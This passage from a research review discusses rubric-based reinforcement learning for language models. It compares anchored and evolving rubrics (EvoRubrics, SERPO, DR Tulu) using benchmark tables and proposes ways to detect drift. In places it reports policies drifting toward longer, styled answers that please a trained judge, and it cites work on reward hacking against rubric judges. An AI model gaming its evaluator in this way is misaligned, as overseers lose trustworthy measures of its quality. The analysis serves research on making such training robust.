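The largest measured effect of an anchor comes from *EvoRubrics*. This method trains a policy and a rubric generator together on HealthBench questions, for which experts have written rubrics. The generator gets an alignment reward when a judge rates its rubric as similar to the expert one. It gets a second reward when the policy uses the generated rubric to revise an answer and the revision scores higher on the expert rubric. In a self-supervised version, the researchers dropped the alignment reward and measured the improvement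 with the generated rubric instead of the expert one.

| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| After fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| Evolving rubrics, no anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |
| Evolving rubrics, with anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |

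RaR-Medicine contains other medical questions, MT-Bench tests conversation, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows explicit constraints. Removing the anchor lowered the score by only 2.6 points on HealthBench Hard, which resembles the training questions, but by 18.8 on RaR-Medicine and 19.4 on FollowBench. The policy without an anchor became better at the kind of question it trained on and worse on the other benchmarks, much as one would expect from drift.

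However, the policy trained on fixed expert rubrics got worse in the same way. Its criteria came entirely from outside, so self-reference can't explain its decline. With this model, the scores held up only when the criteria both evolved and had an anchor. Much of the apparent damage also happened before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning lowered the RaR-Medicine score by 10.4 points, and reinforcement learning without an anchor then lowered it by another 4.0.

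The self-supervised generator was unusually accurate at judging safety questions, with 53.8% against 35.0% for the anchored generator. The researchers see this as a sign of drift and suggest that the generator moved towards the safety concerns in the medical training data. But the fine-tuned model scored 57.5% on those questions before its generator training began, so the emphasis on safety was already there and the anchored generator moved away from it.

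These are single runs with one pass over the data, and the same model judged the answers in both training and evaluation. Training an eight-billion-parameter model with fixed expert rubrics did little harm outside HealthBench. The researchers did not test the self-supervised version at that size.

Guan and colleagues found that expert criteria mattered less once the rubric could evolve.

| Base criteria | Fixed rubric | EvoRubric |
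|---|---|---|
| Written by the untrained model | 38.9 | 45.1 |
| Written by experts | 41.8 | 44.6 |

The table shows HealthBench scores averaged over three runs. Using experts' criteria raised the fixed rubric's score by 2.9 points but did not improve EvoRubric's. There, the model's criteria scored 0.5 points higher, which is less than the usual variation between runs. EvoRubric's generator may have already produced most of what the experts' criteria added. Or the experts' criteria may have had less influence, because the evolving criteria contribute a separate score on the same scale as the base list. Average scores can't distinguish these explanations, though a test of individual requirements could.

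Guan and colleagues also describe Rubric-ARM, which alternately trains the rubric generator and the judge on preference labels (records of which of two answers was preferred). Outside labels are especially important here because both parts of the evaluator change during training and could otherwise converge on a mistaken standard.

### Frozen copies

A frozen copy of the policy keeps the evaluator from changing, but it is only a limited anchor because it adds no new knowledge.

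Wang and colleagues measured the value of this stability in SERPO by training one of the two frozen parts.

| SERPO with Qwen3-4B | HealthBench | MedQA | LLMEval-Med | Answer length relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge and generator | 49.8 | 54.7 | 62.5 | 1.38 |
| Trained judge | 43.2 | 53.7 | 62.2 | 1.76 |
| Trained generator | 43.8 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 1.94 |

Training either part lowered the HealthBench score by at least six points, about as much as never updating the rubrics did. The answers also grew longer while scoring lower, which is consistent with style drift. Scores on the other two benchmarks changed by about a point or less, so the drop was mostly confined to the questions that SERPO trained on.

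Freezing the rubric generator prevents its preference from growing, but the policy can still follow that preference, as in the two-style model. If the generator doesn't know what to do with insulin that has frozen, it also can't learn this once its weights are fixed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics and verdicts may inherit the initial model's biases.

Other experiments suggest that a frozen generator can also become outdated. In DynamicRubric, a policy in its second round of training improved more on all four writing benchmarks with an updated generator than with the previous one. EvoRubric also did better when it trained its generator. Both methods had a further check, which was ranked responses in DynamicRubric and a frozen screening model with a larger judge in EvoRubric. SERPO had no outside information to make up for the stability it lost. Training an evaluator may therefore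 be safe only when something independent corrects it.

EvoLM doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Only a small frozen judge constrained its trained generator, which still beat an untrained generator on average, but not on open-ended writing.

### Why the measured effects are often small

Drift accumulates during training, but many of these comparisons ended early. Zhu and colleagues compared rubrics after 75 steps, and Shao and colleagues did so after 500. DR Tulu's evolving criteria gained their advantage over fixed ones gradually during a much longer run. The benefit of an anchor might also take time to appear.

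Removing one anchor also leaves others in place. A model that writes criteria without searching still has what it learned in its original training, which may be a great deal for a common medical question. A comparison between "search" and "no search" therefore measures what search adds to that knowledge. Search should add more for recent or obscure facts, but none of the studies separates questions by recency or obscurity.

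Benchmark averages are also insensitive to the kind of problem an anchor should prevent. Suppose an anchor adds one missing requirement to a fifth of the questions, and that requirement is worth 5% of the points on each. Even if the policy learns to meet it every time, the average rises by only one percentage point, though the missing advice might matter a great deal to the patients who need it.

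An effect of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a true difference of 1.2 points with 80% probability takes about 11 runs of each version, and most of these ablations used one. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the variation, but not enough to detect differences of this size reliably from single runs.

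Tests designed to detect drift would be more sensitive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a useful first step. A panel of stronger models from different families grades the same answers as the training judge, using the same rubric, which separates the judge's errors from faults in the rubric. Using this method to compare runs with and without an anchor could show whether the anchor had corrected the judge's errors or the rubric's faults.

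### When the anchor is wrong

A wrong anchor can do lasting harm because designers protect anchors from change. Suppose DR Tulu's initial search finds an old leaflet that says an insulin keeps for 28 days when it keeps for 56, and the generator turns this into a persistent criterion worth five of the eight available points. A report with the correct figure could then score at most 0.375, and the pruning rule would never remove the criterion.

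The evolving rubric might not correct the error. If a rollout gives the correct figure, 56 days, and the generator adds an equally weighted criterion for it, reports that say 28 days still meet the old criterion while reports that say 56 days meet the new one. Both get the same score, so the rubric no longer rewards one figure over the other.

A reference is useful only if it is right more often than the criteria it replaces. A reference can easily meet this condition for obscure facts, which small models often get wrong, but an arbitrary web page is less likely to meet it when a strong model already knows the subject. DeepRubric makes errors easier to trace by storing the supporting documents with each factual criterion. If the system also stored the documents' dates, it could search again for facts that are likely to change.

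### Combining anchors

The anchors fail in different ways, so a research agent would probably need several of them. The following combination is an inference from the separate results, and no study has tested it.

The base of the rubric could come from an evidence tree or from experts, without using any rollouts, and stay in use for the whole run unless someone finds an error. This need not be expensive for common questions. Zhu and colleagues spent about $180 on commercial models to build their 9,000 questions and rubrics.

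These criteria would be worth keeping even when every report meets them. Suppose all eight reports warn about hot cars at first and two later drop the warning. If nothing else separates the reports, those two get advantages of −1.73 and the other six get 0.58, so training pushes the model to include the warning again. If the criterion had been deleted, nothing in training would discourage the model from dropping the warning.

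A second group of criteria could still come from the policy's answers, since fixed rubrics seem to stop making useful distinctions between answers. Each new factual criterion would need support from a document, which should be found by searching with the question or the claim rather than taken from what the policy retrieved. A screening model from another family would be less likely than a frozen copy of the policy to share its misconceptions.

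Researchers could check which way the whole rubric is drifting by having experts rank a small set of reports, some plain but complete and others polished but missing something important. If the evolving criteria began to favour the polished reports, the researchers could correct the generator before the policy had moved far. They would need to replace the reports periodically, because a generator trained on the same few rankings could learn to reproduce them without getting better at judging new reports.
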